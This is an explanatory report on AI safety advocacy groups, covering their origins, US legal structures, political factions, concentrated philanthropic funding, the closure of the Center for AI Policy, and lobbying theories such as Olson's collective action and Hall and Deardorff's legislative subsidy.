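# AI safety advocacy groups: how they grew and how they gain influence

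## What AI safety advocacy groups are and where they stand in civil society

AI safety advocacy groups are non-profit organisations that try to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by changing government policy, company conduct or public opinion. These risks include engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, humans losing control of AI systems and, at the extreme, human extinction. A few groups grew out of research circles that formed around 2000, but most were founded after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

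AI safety advocacy groups belong to civil society, the part of public life that is neither the state nor business. UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Civil Society* reproduces a 2004 definition from a United Nations panel, which describes civil society as associations that citizens join voluntarily to promote their interests and beliefs. These include trade unions, religious organisations, universities and social movements. The World Bank's definition, quoted in Jezard's *Who and what is 'civil society?'* (2018), also names foundations, so foundations that fund AI safety work count too. Definitions differ on which other organisations count. *Civil society organizations*, a glossary entry from ESCWA, the UN commission for Western Asia, excludes political parties and firms but notes that some definitions include media companies and private schools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists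 civil society and industry reviewers separately, and places NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, under civil society.

An advocacy group tries to influence a decision that somebody else has to make. By contrast, think tanks such as RAND produce analysis and proposals, research institutes produce findings, and funders give grants. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that recommends this work, quotes a policy expert on the difference: "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." Many organisations do several of these jobs. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for example, gives grants, runs conferences, grades AI companies on their safety practices and lobbies in Washington and Brussels. A safety team inside an AI company may do similar research to an institute, but it is not part of civil society because it answers to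 the company's management.

### Legal forms in the United States

How much political work a US non-profit may do depends on its tax status. Aprill (2019) explains in *Examining the Landscape of 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations* that donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. It may also campaign in elections if this is not its primary activity, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*. Aprill reports that some read this condition as allowing campaign work to make up as much as 49% of what the organisation does.

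Another attraction is that the identities of large donors generally stay confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Non-profits of both kinds do have to report their political activities to the tax authority, which makes that information public.

Under election law, super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, and they must disclose their donors. If a donor is a 501(c)(4) non-profit, however, the filing lists the non-profit but not its own donors.

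The legal forms work best in combination. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building charity, has a separate Action Fund for advocacy. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the US non-profit Higher Ground Institute, describes a larger structure in which the AI company Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The Alliance for Secure AI, by contrast, is a 501(c)(3), so it can buy advertisements about the dangers of AI but cannot tell anyone how to vote.

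### From a mailing list to public campaigns

The movement's founders at first wanted advanced AI to arrive sooner. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen starts the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological and political limits. Its members included a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI to speed up the creation of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or beat humans at any mental task).

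The institute then reversed course. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make such a system "friendly" as early as 2001. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by 2005 the institute was working to counter the danger because its staff had realised that a superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at virtually all mental tasks) might wipe out humanity. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the same year the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up FLI.

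For years the AI safety movement was a small intellectual community. Its members met on LessWrong, a blog about clear thinking, and later through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. They were also close to the people building AI. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor, and several of the researchers most worried about AI later joined OpenAI or founded Anthropic.

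Campos and Schiff call the result an elite-led project and contrast it with mass movements such as those for the climate and for animal welfare. They argue that the difference goes back to how each movement described its problem. Climate and animal campaigners treated theirs as a social problem early on, so ordinary supporters could help by eating less meat, recycling or marching. MIRI and the Oxford institute treated AI risk mainly as an unsolved technical problem, which left little for people without advanced computer science skills to do. This approach had advantages. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. But it also left the movement dependent on a few rich donors, short of people who would protest or call their representatives, and on worse terms with AI ethics groups than with the industry.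 Campos founded SaferAI, a non-profit in the same field, so this criticism comes partly from within the movement.

ChatGPT prompted funders and researchers who had concentrated on technical questions to move into policy, and a growing minority turned to public activism. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after reading Bostrom's book. ControlAI in London, Americans for Responsible Innovation in Washington and Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area started around the same time. The Alliance for Secure AI followed in 2025 under Brendan Steinhauser, an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement. Encode, a youth-led group, is older than the others and dates from 2020.

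It is debatable how well the elite label still fits. Campos and Schiff described the movement up to about 2024 and found that its protest wing was very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts. By September 2026 more than a million people had signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders had endorsed it. But signing takes little effort, so the signatures are weak evidence of an organised membership. The building of data centres near people's homes is the AI issue that has most clearly moved large numbers of American voters, and safety groups did not start the fight over it.

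### What the groups ask for, and how

Transparency is the mildest of their demands. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents to the government. Neither law limits how capable a model a company can build. 80,000 Hours says that advocates played a crucial part in both laws and that elected officials and their staff also shaped them.

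Under licensing, a developer would need permission before going ahead. PauseAI's programme amounts to a strict version of this. It would ban training general AI systems unless their safety can be guaranteed, ban releasing models with dangerous capabilities, and set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. FLI's declaration calls for a looser rule that would require testing consumer-facing systems before release.

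A pause would temporarily stop the training of the most powerful general systems. FLI's open letter of March 2023 proposed six months. PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A ban on superintelligence is narrower, since companies could still make ordinary AI products, but it would prohibit a goal that several of them have set. FLI's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. In practice, this is close to PauseAI's open-ended pause. Stop AI wants a permanent ban.

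| Group | Main demands | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Project | State transparency laws | Insider: developing and co-sponsoring bills |
| Encode | Transparency and child-protection laws | Insider: state and federal lobbying, coalitions |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A federal framework, export controls, no blocking of state AI laws | Insider: lobbying, endorsing bills |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Federal minimum rules that states may exceed | Mostly outsider: advertising, press, lawsuits |
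| Future of Life Institute | Testing before release, conditional ban on superintelligence | Both: lobbying, open letters, company ratings |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Both: briefing lawmakers, public campaigns |
| PauseAI | Open-ended pause, international agency | Mostly outsider: protests, volunteers |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban | Outsider: civil disobedience |

Insider methods work through private access to decision-makers, and outsider methods through public pressure. Milder demands tend to go with insider methods, because a lobbyist who needs a senator's vote this year will ask for something the senator might support. But the link between demands and methods is loose. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, which *Politico* had described as taking a middle-ground approach, joined other non-profits in suing AI companies to freeze new models.

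Some groups do not fit on a scale from transparency to a ban. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund currently emphasizes the security of advanced chips, and the AI Policy Network works on both chip security and preparing the US government for artificial general intelligence.

### The camps in AI politics

AI safety groups are one of many parties to the debate over AI. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea that the debate has two opposing sides, and Gage counts six factions in American AI politics as of November 2026.

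The faction called AI Safety holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading developers need binding rules now, and that both political parties have to take responsibility for the issue. Its main opponent is the Tech Right, whose backers include venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and argues that regulation protects established firms and helps China. It wants a single federal law that overrides state laws, an approach known as preemption.

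AI Ethics groups concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Justen traces these groups to mid-2010s research on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. According to Gage, they spend nothing on elections. They still have influence, and Campos and Schiff observe that government AI strategies overwhelmingly include long sections on ethics.

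Two populist factions distrust the companies more than the technology. The AI Populists, on the left, focus on who holds power over AI. Gage writes in the September edition of the guide that they use more immediate harms, such as job losses and deepfakes, to recruit people for demands about wealth and control, and that moratoriums on data centres are their main means of pressure. The MAGA Populists come from Donald Trump's base. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their worries as displaced workers, an unaccountable elite and damage to families and local communities, and concedes that their proposals are sometimes vague. The remaining faction, the Pragmatists, work on the text of bills and leave campaigning to others.

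These camps can mean different things by "safety". In Gage's glossary, it means preventing extinction to the safety faction, preventing discrimination to the ethics faction and protecting children to the MAGA Populists. The Tech Right sees it as a cover for rules that would favour the biggest companies. Alliances therefore form issue by issue. In 2025, safety groups, child-protection advocates, artists and state officials fought together against a federal moratorium on state AI laws without needing to agree on what AI might eventually do.

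Any such map simplifies, and the number of camps depends on who draws it and when. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) identifies three. Justen, who works for a journalism centre with funding from the largest AI safety donor, sorts the main camps of 2025 into four and warns that a person's exact beliefs can't be inferred from their camp. It can also be unclear who speaks for a faction. Humans First, a group that claims to represent the MAGA base, has no access to the White House, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

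Critics define the safety camp more narrowly than its members would. *Whose Safety?* (2026) presents it as a community of researchers with common methods and overlapping funders, and cites work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the community's ideas to the eugenics tradition. The paper's description of shared methods and funders is close to what Campos and Schiff report about the circle around MIRI and Oxford. It fits the camp as a whole less well, because the camp now includes a Tea Party organiser and a youth group.

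The line between the safety camp and industry is also blurred. Anthropic, which is racing to build the most capable AI, is the main funder of the safety faction's election network. Gage's map groups Yudkowsky's followers, who want development shut down, with the people who see Anthropic as the best hope of a good outcome, all under the heading "AI Safety".

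## How the groups multiplied: staff, money and dependence on a few donors

In 2022 about 100 people worked on AI safety policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 there were an estimated 500, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), and about 600 more people did technical safety research. Most of the 500 were not advocates, and part of the growth probably comes from more thorough counting.

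### Counting the staff

McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, and estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. For organisations that also worked on other subjects, McAleese guessed what share of the staff to include. One version of the analysis lists 45 organisations with 489 staff, and another lists 49 with 500.

The fivefold growth is doubtful. McAleese's own trend lines show growth of about 30% a year, which would have turned 100 people in 2022 into about 220 by 2025. Organisations founded before 2022 also employ about half of the 2025 staff. Some of them have surely grown, but the 2022 estimate probably also missed many people.

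The total is also a poor guide to the size of the advocacy groups. It includes 85 people at the European AI Office and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and 20 at OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least a fifth of the staff work for governments or companies. Research centres with broad interests inflate it further. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, is listed with 25 staff, but one employee commented that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. But the 45-organisation version also leaves out several groups that lobby, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network.

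In that version, only nine organisations are labelled "advocacy", with 79 staff between them, 20 of whom work for PauseAI. Encode is not among the nine because McAleese lists it under governance. Adding Encode and the missing lobbying groups would suggest roughly 100 to 200 professional advocates worldwide in 2025, though nobody has counted them properly.

There does not seem to be a comparable count for 2026. The closest is a rough estimate in Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but it covers staff at AI companies, not advocates. The field has very likely grown since McAleese's count, because its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has been trying to expand it. Its *Project Tailwind*, for example, calls for founders to start ambitious new AI safety initiatives.

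### Who pays

Most of these organisations depend on donations. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that much of the field's most influential work, including the campaign that stopped a federal moratorium on state AI laws, depends on philanthropy. Campos and Schiff write that the field began with money from a few private donors, and that the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor.

The table gives estimates from the summer of 2026 for the main funders of AI safety as a whole. Most of this money goes to research and training.

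| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400M | $1B | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
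| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Various donors, through an open platform |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Many of these figures are guesses. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it has published. The 2026 figure for Longview is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through each other.

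The $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving in 2026 is especially uncertain. Coefficient Giving gave just over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation warns in the letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff may spend their time helping to start organisations that can use more money later. Its grants for technical AI safety, however, more than tripled in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million.

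Even allowing for large errors in these figures, the money is very concentrated. The funders in the table gave about $540 million in 2025, and roughly three-quarters of it came from Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied about four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed that year across all causes. If it supplied the same share of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, the couple paid for well over half of the $540 million.

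FLI is a partial exception. It is the advocacy group least dependent on the big funders, but its independence came from one donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens with a paper value of about $665 million. A charity can get much less than the paper value when it sells a cryptocurrency gift, but FLI has not needed to do much fundraising since. It now makes grants to other groups, including Encode.

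By 2026 the field was getting new donors, many of whom had become wealthy through the AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that $40 billion a year in giving depended on two stock-market listings, more than twenty times what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Much of any windfall would probably go to other causes, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's planned grants do.

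More donors would make the groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the groups' funding would depend more on the price of AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), the founder of Manifund asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of this above 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so the old and new donors could lose money at the same time. Another commenter replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled.

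### Why so little goes to lobbying

Advocacy gets only a small part of this money. A former employee of one lobbying group estimated in 2025 that around $20 million a year went to lobbying and similar work, about 2.5% of the perhaps $800 million for AI safety altogether. The former employee thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, since many donors keep political gifts private. For comparison, Stan reports that Redwood Research, a technical safety non-profit, is funded by a $36 million grant.

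The total rose sharply in the 2026 election year. Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But the group works with three political action committees, so its budget is a poor measure of the money available for ordinary lobbying.

Tax is one reason for the gap, since donors cannot deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity in 2026. Under the current rules, the first 0.5% of income that a person gives away earns no deduction, and the federal tax saving is at most 35% of the rest:

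- Part with no deduction: 0.5% × $5,000,000 = $25,000
- Deductible part: $1,000,000 − $25,000 = $975,000
- Tax saved: 35% × $975,000 = $341,250
- Cost to the donor: $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750

For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group. The lobbying gift therefore does more good only if each dollar achieves at least 1.5 times as much as a dollar given to the charity. State taxes can raise this threshold, and gifts of shares need a different calculation. The tax advantage disappears for small gifts. For example, someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction whether the money goes to the charity or the lobbying group.

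Institutions face more obstacles than individuals do in giving to a 501(c)(4). A private foundation has to monitor closely how the recipient spends the money, and many donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity) and company matching schemes can't give to one at all. By one estimate, these restrictions put about 38% of American giving out of reach.

Tax can't be the whole explanation, because PauseAI's American branch is short of money too, even though it is a 501(c)(3) and gifts to it are deductible. Some funders consider advocacy riskier than research. A failed research project mostly wastes effort, whereas clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law. Congress rarely repeals laws, so a mistake could last for decades. Advocates answer that AI is becoming a partisan issue anyway, and that research is of little use if nobody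 takes its results to lawmakers.

It is also hard to tell whether advocacy works. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers people in the field worry about may only appear in the future, so they get little feedback on their strategies. Governance research has the same problem, but a researcher can at least show a funder a finished paper, while a lobbyist may have only a list of private meetings and a bill that did not pass.

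### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

An advocacy group can fail quickly when a few funders lose interest, as the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in Washington in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4). It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and to set up an office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. It did not call for a pause, because its staff found that congressional aides quickly ended meetings when the subject came up.

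The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) raised money easily at first. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He estimated that it took about 80 hours of work to hire someone and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. CAIP grew to ten staff and cost about $1.6 million a year to run.

Funding for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) stopped in 2025. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund all declined to fund it. By May, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. According to its own notice, it stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or about $900,000 in total. Coefficient Giving spent more than that on AI safety on an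 average day in 2025.

Green-Lowe blamed the way funders make decisions. He counted about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate on the funders' AI safety teams, and thought this made the teams more comfortable with research proposals. He also complained that the funders had no written scoring system. Open Philanthropy publishes general criteria, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but it gave CAIP no scores or targets when it rejected the group. From his earlier work with homelessness services, Green-Lowe was used to funders who awarded points for specific results and published the scores.

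Green-Lowe also thought CAIP's reputation fell because funders read too much into a co-founder's departure in the spring of 2024. The co-founder had left less than a year after the launch, partly because political change had proved harder than expected.

Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it had an especially high bar for funding 501(c)(4) groups, that other advocacy organisations were now doing good work, and that it had doubts about CAIP's political skills. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI products and AI that could kill everyone. Another grantmaker defended the lack of fixed targets, saying that groups would learn to game them, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings as well as their number.

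A former CAIP employee who still thought its work valuable wrote that it had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and never settled on a clear strategy. Outsiders warned individual donors against funding CAIP when so many experienced funders had declined. They argued that those funders probably had a reason, and that funders have strong incentives not to make their criticism public.

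CAIP's results don't settle the argument. It reported 406 meetings with congressional offices and said that three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. It would not name the offices, so outsiders can't check this, and none of the three bills became law. Green-Lowe saw the meetings as preparation for a crisis in which Congress might suddenly want a ready-made proposal, but CAIP closed before anyone could find out whether that plan would work.

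CAIP's closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general. Open Philanthropy had recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024, and Tallinn's fund had supported CAIP more than once. The closure is better evidence of how vulnerable these groups are to the decisions of a few funders, whether or not those decisions are right. CAIP had no large dues-paying membership, and only a handful of institutions could replace its budget. After most of them declined, it closed within weeks.

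### The charge that donors manufactured the movement

Critics outside the field object to the influence of this concentrated funding. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices through a fellowship programme. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced grants from donors in the effective altruism movement and argues that they make the fears of a small group look like a broad consensus. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would serve its own interests.

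A few donors paid for much of the field, as critics say. The largest, Coefficient Giving, writes that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". One example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It was a students' side project when Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, and its first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

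Some of the money also goes to the press. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI. 80,000 Hours itself says that a mainstream news story about an alarming AI development will probably quote someone whose work depends on grants. Readers may therefore think journalists and experts are independent of one another when they share a funder. This is a good reason for them to disclose their funding, but it doesn't show that the funder told any of them what to say.

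Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First Action, said in a press release quoted by Axios that voters are "firmly pro-safeguards". If so, donors are paying to promote opinions people already hold, though Carson has an obvious interest in saying so. Advocates also point out that the AI industry spends far more on lobbying than they do. Neither argument disproves that donors built the organisations, but the industry's spending makes it harder to believe that money alone explains the groups' successes.

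A movement whose early money came from one source can still gain real support later. Coefficient Giving says it was the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing, known as YIMBY ("yes in my back yard"). The first grants were small, and the campaign has since helped to win major housing laws in New York and California. Coefficient Giving is not a neutral judge of its own grants, but Americans would very likely worry about rent without them.

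People within the movement have the opposite suspicion, that donors make it too gentle with the AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, is married to Anthropic's president, and several major donors have money in AI. Some supporters wonder whether these ties make funders reluctant to pay for pressure on the companies. Most of them suspect a subtle bias toward people who share the funders' trust in the companies. They do not accuse anyone of greed, since Moskovitz is giving away most of his fortune. The low share of money for lobbying fits this theory, but it also fits the explanations about tax and risk.

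Funding records can't show which of these suspicions is right. Public grant lists and tax filings show that a funder paid a group, and usually how much. They are incomplete, because Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant, Longview publishes few of the grants it recommends, and 501(c)(4) groups can keep their donors' names confidential. Even a complete list would not show whether a group would have found other donors, or what its staff believed before anyone paid them. The history helps a little with the last question, because MIRI's staff became convinced in 2005 that AI could wipe out humanity, ten years before Coefficient Giving started funding the field.

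## Why a small group can outweigh a large one: theories and how to test them

AI safety groups depend on a few rich donors, and economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests that most campaigns for the public's benefit will have the same problem. If a campaign wins safer AI, everyone benefits, including people who gave nothing. A self-interested person will therefore let others pay, which economists call free-riding. If enough people reason this way, the campaign never starts.

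### Who gets organised

The problem disappears if one member of the group gains enough to pay for everything. Let V be the benefit to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining it. That member will pay the full cost alone if:

F × V > C

Suppose a proposed AI safety rule would cost five companies $500 million in total. It would also bring 100 million people benefits worth $10 each, or $1 billion altogether. Either side can get its way with a $20 million lobbying campaign if the other side does nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

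| Who | F | V | F × V | Would pay $20M alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company | 40% | $500M | $200M | Yes |
| Smallest company | 5% | $500M | $25M | Yes |
| One member of the public | 1 in 100 million | $1B | $10 | No |

The public has twice as much at stake as the companies, but only the companies have a reason to act. Small donations don't solve the problem, because someone who gives $20 pays for only a millionth of the campaign. That donation accounts for a millionth of the person's $10 benefit, or a thousandth of a cent.

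A rich donor would also gain only $10 personally, so they would pay for the campaign only out of concern for other people. If the donor values each dollar that others gain at more than two cents, the rule is worth over $20 million to the donor, who will pay for the whole campaign. A teacher may care just as much but have only $100 to give, and somebody would have to find 200,000 such teachers to fund the campaign. A few large donors can therefore give a scattered public a lobby it would otherwise lack, but those donors also decide what the lobby asks for.

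Campaigns can fail, so each party must multiply its benefit by the increase in the chance of success. If spending $20 million raises that chance by 25 percentage points, the largest company still pays because it expects to gain $50 million, but the smallest does not because it expects to gain only $6.25 million. To justify giving, the donor must now value a dollar gained by others at more than eight cents. Nobody knows how much spending changes the chance of success, which is one reason funders disagree about advocacy.

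Large groups sometimes have the advantage. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, built a model in which the burden of lobbying grows faster than the effort a member puts in. If doubling the effort makes the burden at least four times as heavy, larger groups are more effective because they can spread the work among more people. This fits volunteer work better than donations, since a thousand people can each spare an hour more easily than one person can spare a thousand hours. Large groups also do better when members don't have to divide what they win. Protection from extinction is an extreme example, because saving one person's life takes nothing away from the others.

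### How well money predicts success

Industry's advantage in organising does not guarantee that it wins. In the largest study of the question, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the US federal government for four years each. It identified 214 sides across these issues and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

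Existing policy was a much bigger obstacle than a lack of money. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. PPI, a Washington think tank, considers the remaining 40% a high success rate for a city where it is hard to get anything done. It interprets the study as showing that opposing sides block each other for years until policy suddenly changes. Nobody can predict when this will happen, so a group needs enough money to last until then. Money may therefore matter for survival even if the richer side doesn't usually win.

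There are other reasons to be careful with the 5% figure. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides cancels out, while the positions of a few entrenched groups still affect which policies pass. The sample also leaves out issues that never had a lobby, which is where Mancur Olson's theory predicts the public will lose most often.

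Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 98-issue study, add that business does well when it has no opponent or when its opponents can't contest every decision. A group with ten employees might match an industry on one bill, but it can't also follow every committee, agency and court case.

The advantage of existing policy hinders AI safety groups when they want a new law but helps them when they want to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Blocking such an override is therefore weaker evidence of a group's strength than winning a new law.

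### Helping lawmakers who already agree

If money rarely decides the outcome, small groups need some other way to have an effect. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) questions the common view that interest groups buy votes, because the prices are implausibly low. One careful analysis implied that farm groups had won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by just $180. Lobbyists also spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be an odd way to buy votes or change minds.

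Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators have too little time and staff to work on everything they care about. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can draft an amendment, write a speech or find out how colleagues plan to vote. This lets the legislator do more on a goal they both share.

The effect depends on how the lobbyist offers the help. Suppose an aide works 100 hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist's briefing that saves the aide five hours frees that time for any issue. If the aide still spends a tenth of the time on AI, only half an hour of the five goes to AI. Now suppose the lobbyist instead matches every hour the aide spends on AI. An hour of the aide's time now gets twice as much done on AI but no more on other issues, so the aide might increase AI work to 15 hours, making 30 with the lobbyist's share. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to matching,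 because a legislator has to contribute things the lobbyist lacks, such as access to the legislative process.

Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome small, like-minded public interest groups even if they have no voters or campaign money to offer. But the group needs an ally to begin with, preferably a committee leader with good staff and control over the agenda. Trying to change a legislator's mind makes sense mainly when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is uncertain.

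Richer groups can also afford to give more help, so the theory does not remove industry's advantage. Hall and Deardorff offered their predictions for others to test. The older view is still common. Serlin and You (2026) write that most research on trade lobbying either leaves the process unspecified or assumes an exchange of favours, even though much of the evidence on lobbying suggests otherwise.

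### When officials turn to experts

Experts can have more influence when officials don't know which policy would serve their own interests. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

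In Haas's account, the process usually begins when a crisis or an alarming scientific finding disrupts officials' habits. Officials ask specialists what is going on, and the specialists explain the causes, rule out some policies and suggest others. If members of the network then get jobs in governments and international agencies, their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas and others in the same volume apply this idea to protection of the ozone layer, nuclear arms control and whaling, among other cases.

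The whaling case, which involved whale scientists, whaling industry managers and environmentalists, shows how experts differ from campaigners. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would continue. By this test, most AI safety advocacy groups are probably interest groups, though they work with researchers who may belong to an epistemic community.

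Disagreement weakens experts' influence. Haas writes that when they split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so advocates would probably have more influence with narrower claims that most researchers accept.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later research on the theory focused on scientists and examined single cases. A single case can show how experts influenced a decision, but not how often similar experts failed.

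### Bringing in the public

A group that is losing a private argument can try to make it public. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that a third person who joins a fight between two others changes it no matter what he does. One side can fix the outcome by keeping the dispute so small that everyone knows in advance who is stronger. The losing side therefore has a reason to bring in the public or the government. Schattschneider thought that legislative delays and the separation of powers help the losing side by giving people more occasions to agitate.

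Widening a conflict is risky because the new participants have their own goals. Someone who joins an AI campaign because of electricity prices may lose interest once a data centre moves elsewhere. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to a cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws the public's attention away. A war or recession could do this to AI safety even if nobody refuted the case for it.

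Schattschneider called this a way of looking at politics and said that it could not be proved. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) developed a related idea by comparing the rules on corporate control, such as those for hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters pay little attention to these rules. Organised managers were able to shape them more through their capacity to lobby and legislators' deference to them than through campaign donations. Business has less of an advantage when voters start paying attention to an issue, and Culpepper uses executive pay as an example.

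Ten years later, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) reviewed newer research and concluded that business had changed but quiet politics was still thriving.

This suggests that publicity should help AI safety groups against industry. But a small group that has good relations with a few lawmakers may also benefit from low public attention, because it can work on a technical provision before the parties take sides. Publicity can also fade after a law passes, when officials still have to write the detailed rules and companies can afford to stay involved.

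### Waiting for the right moment

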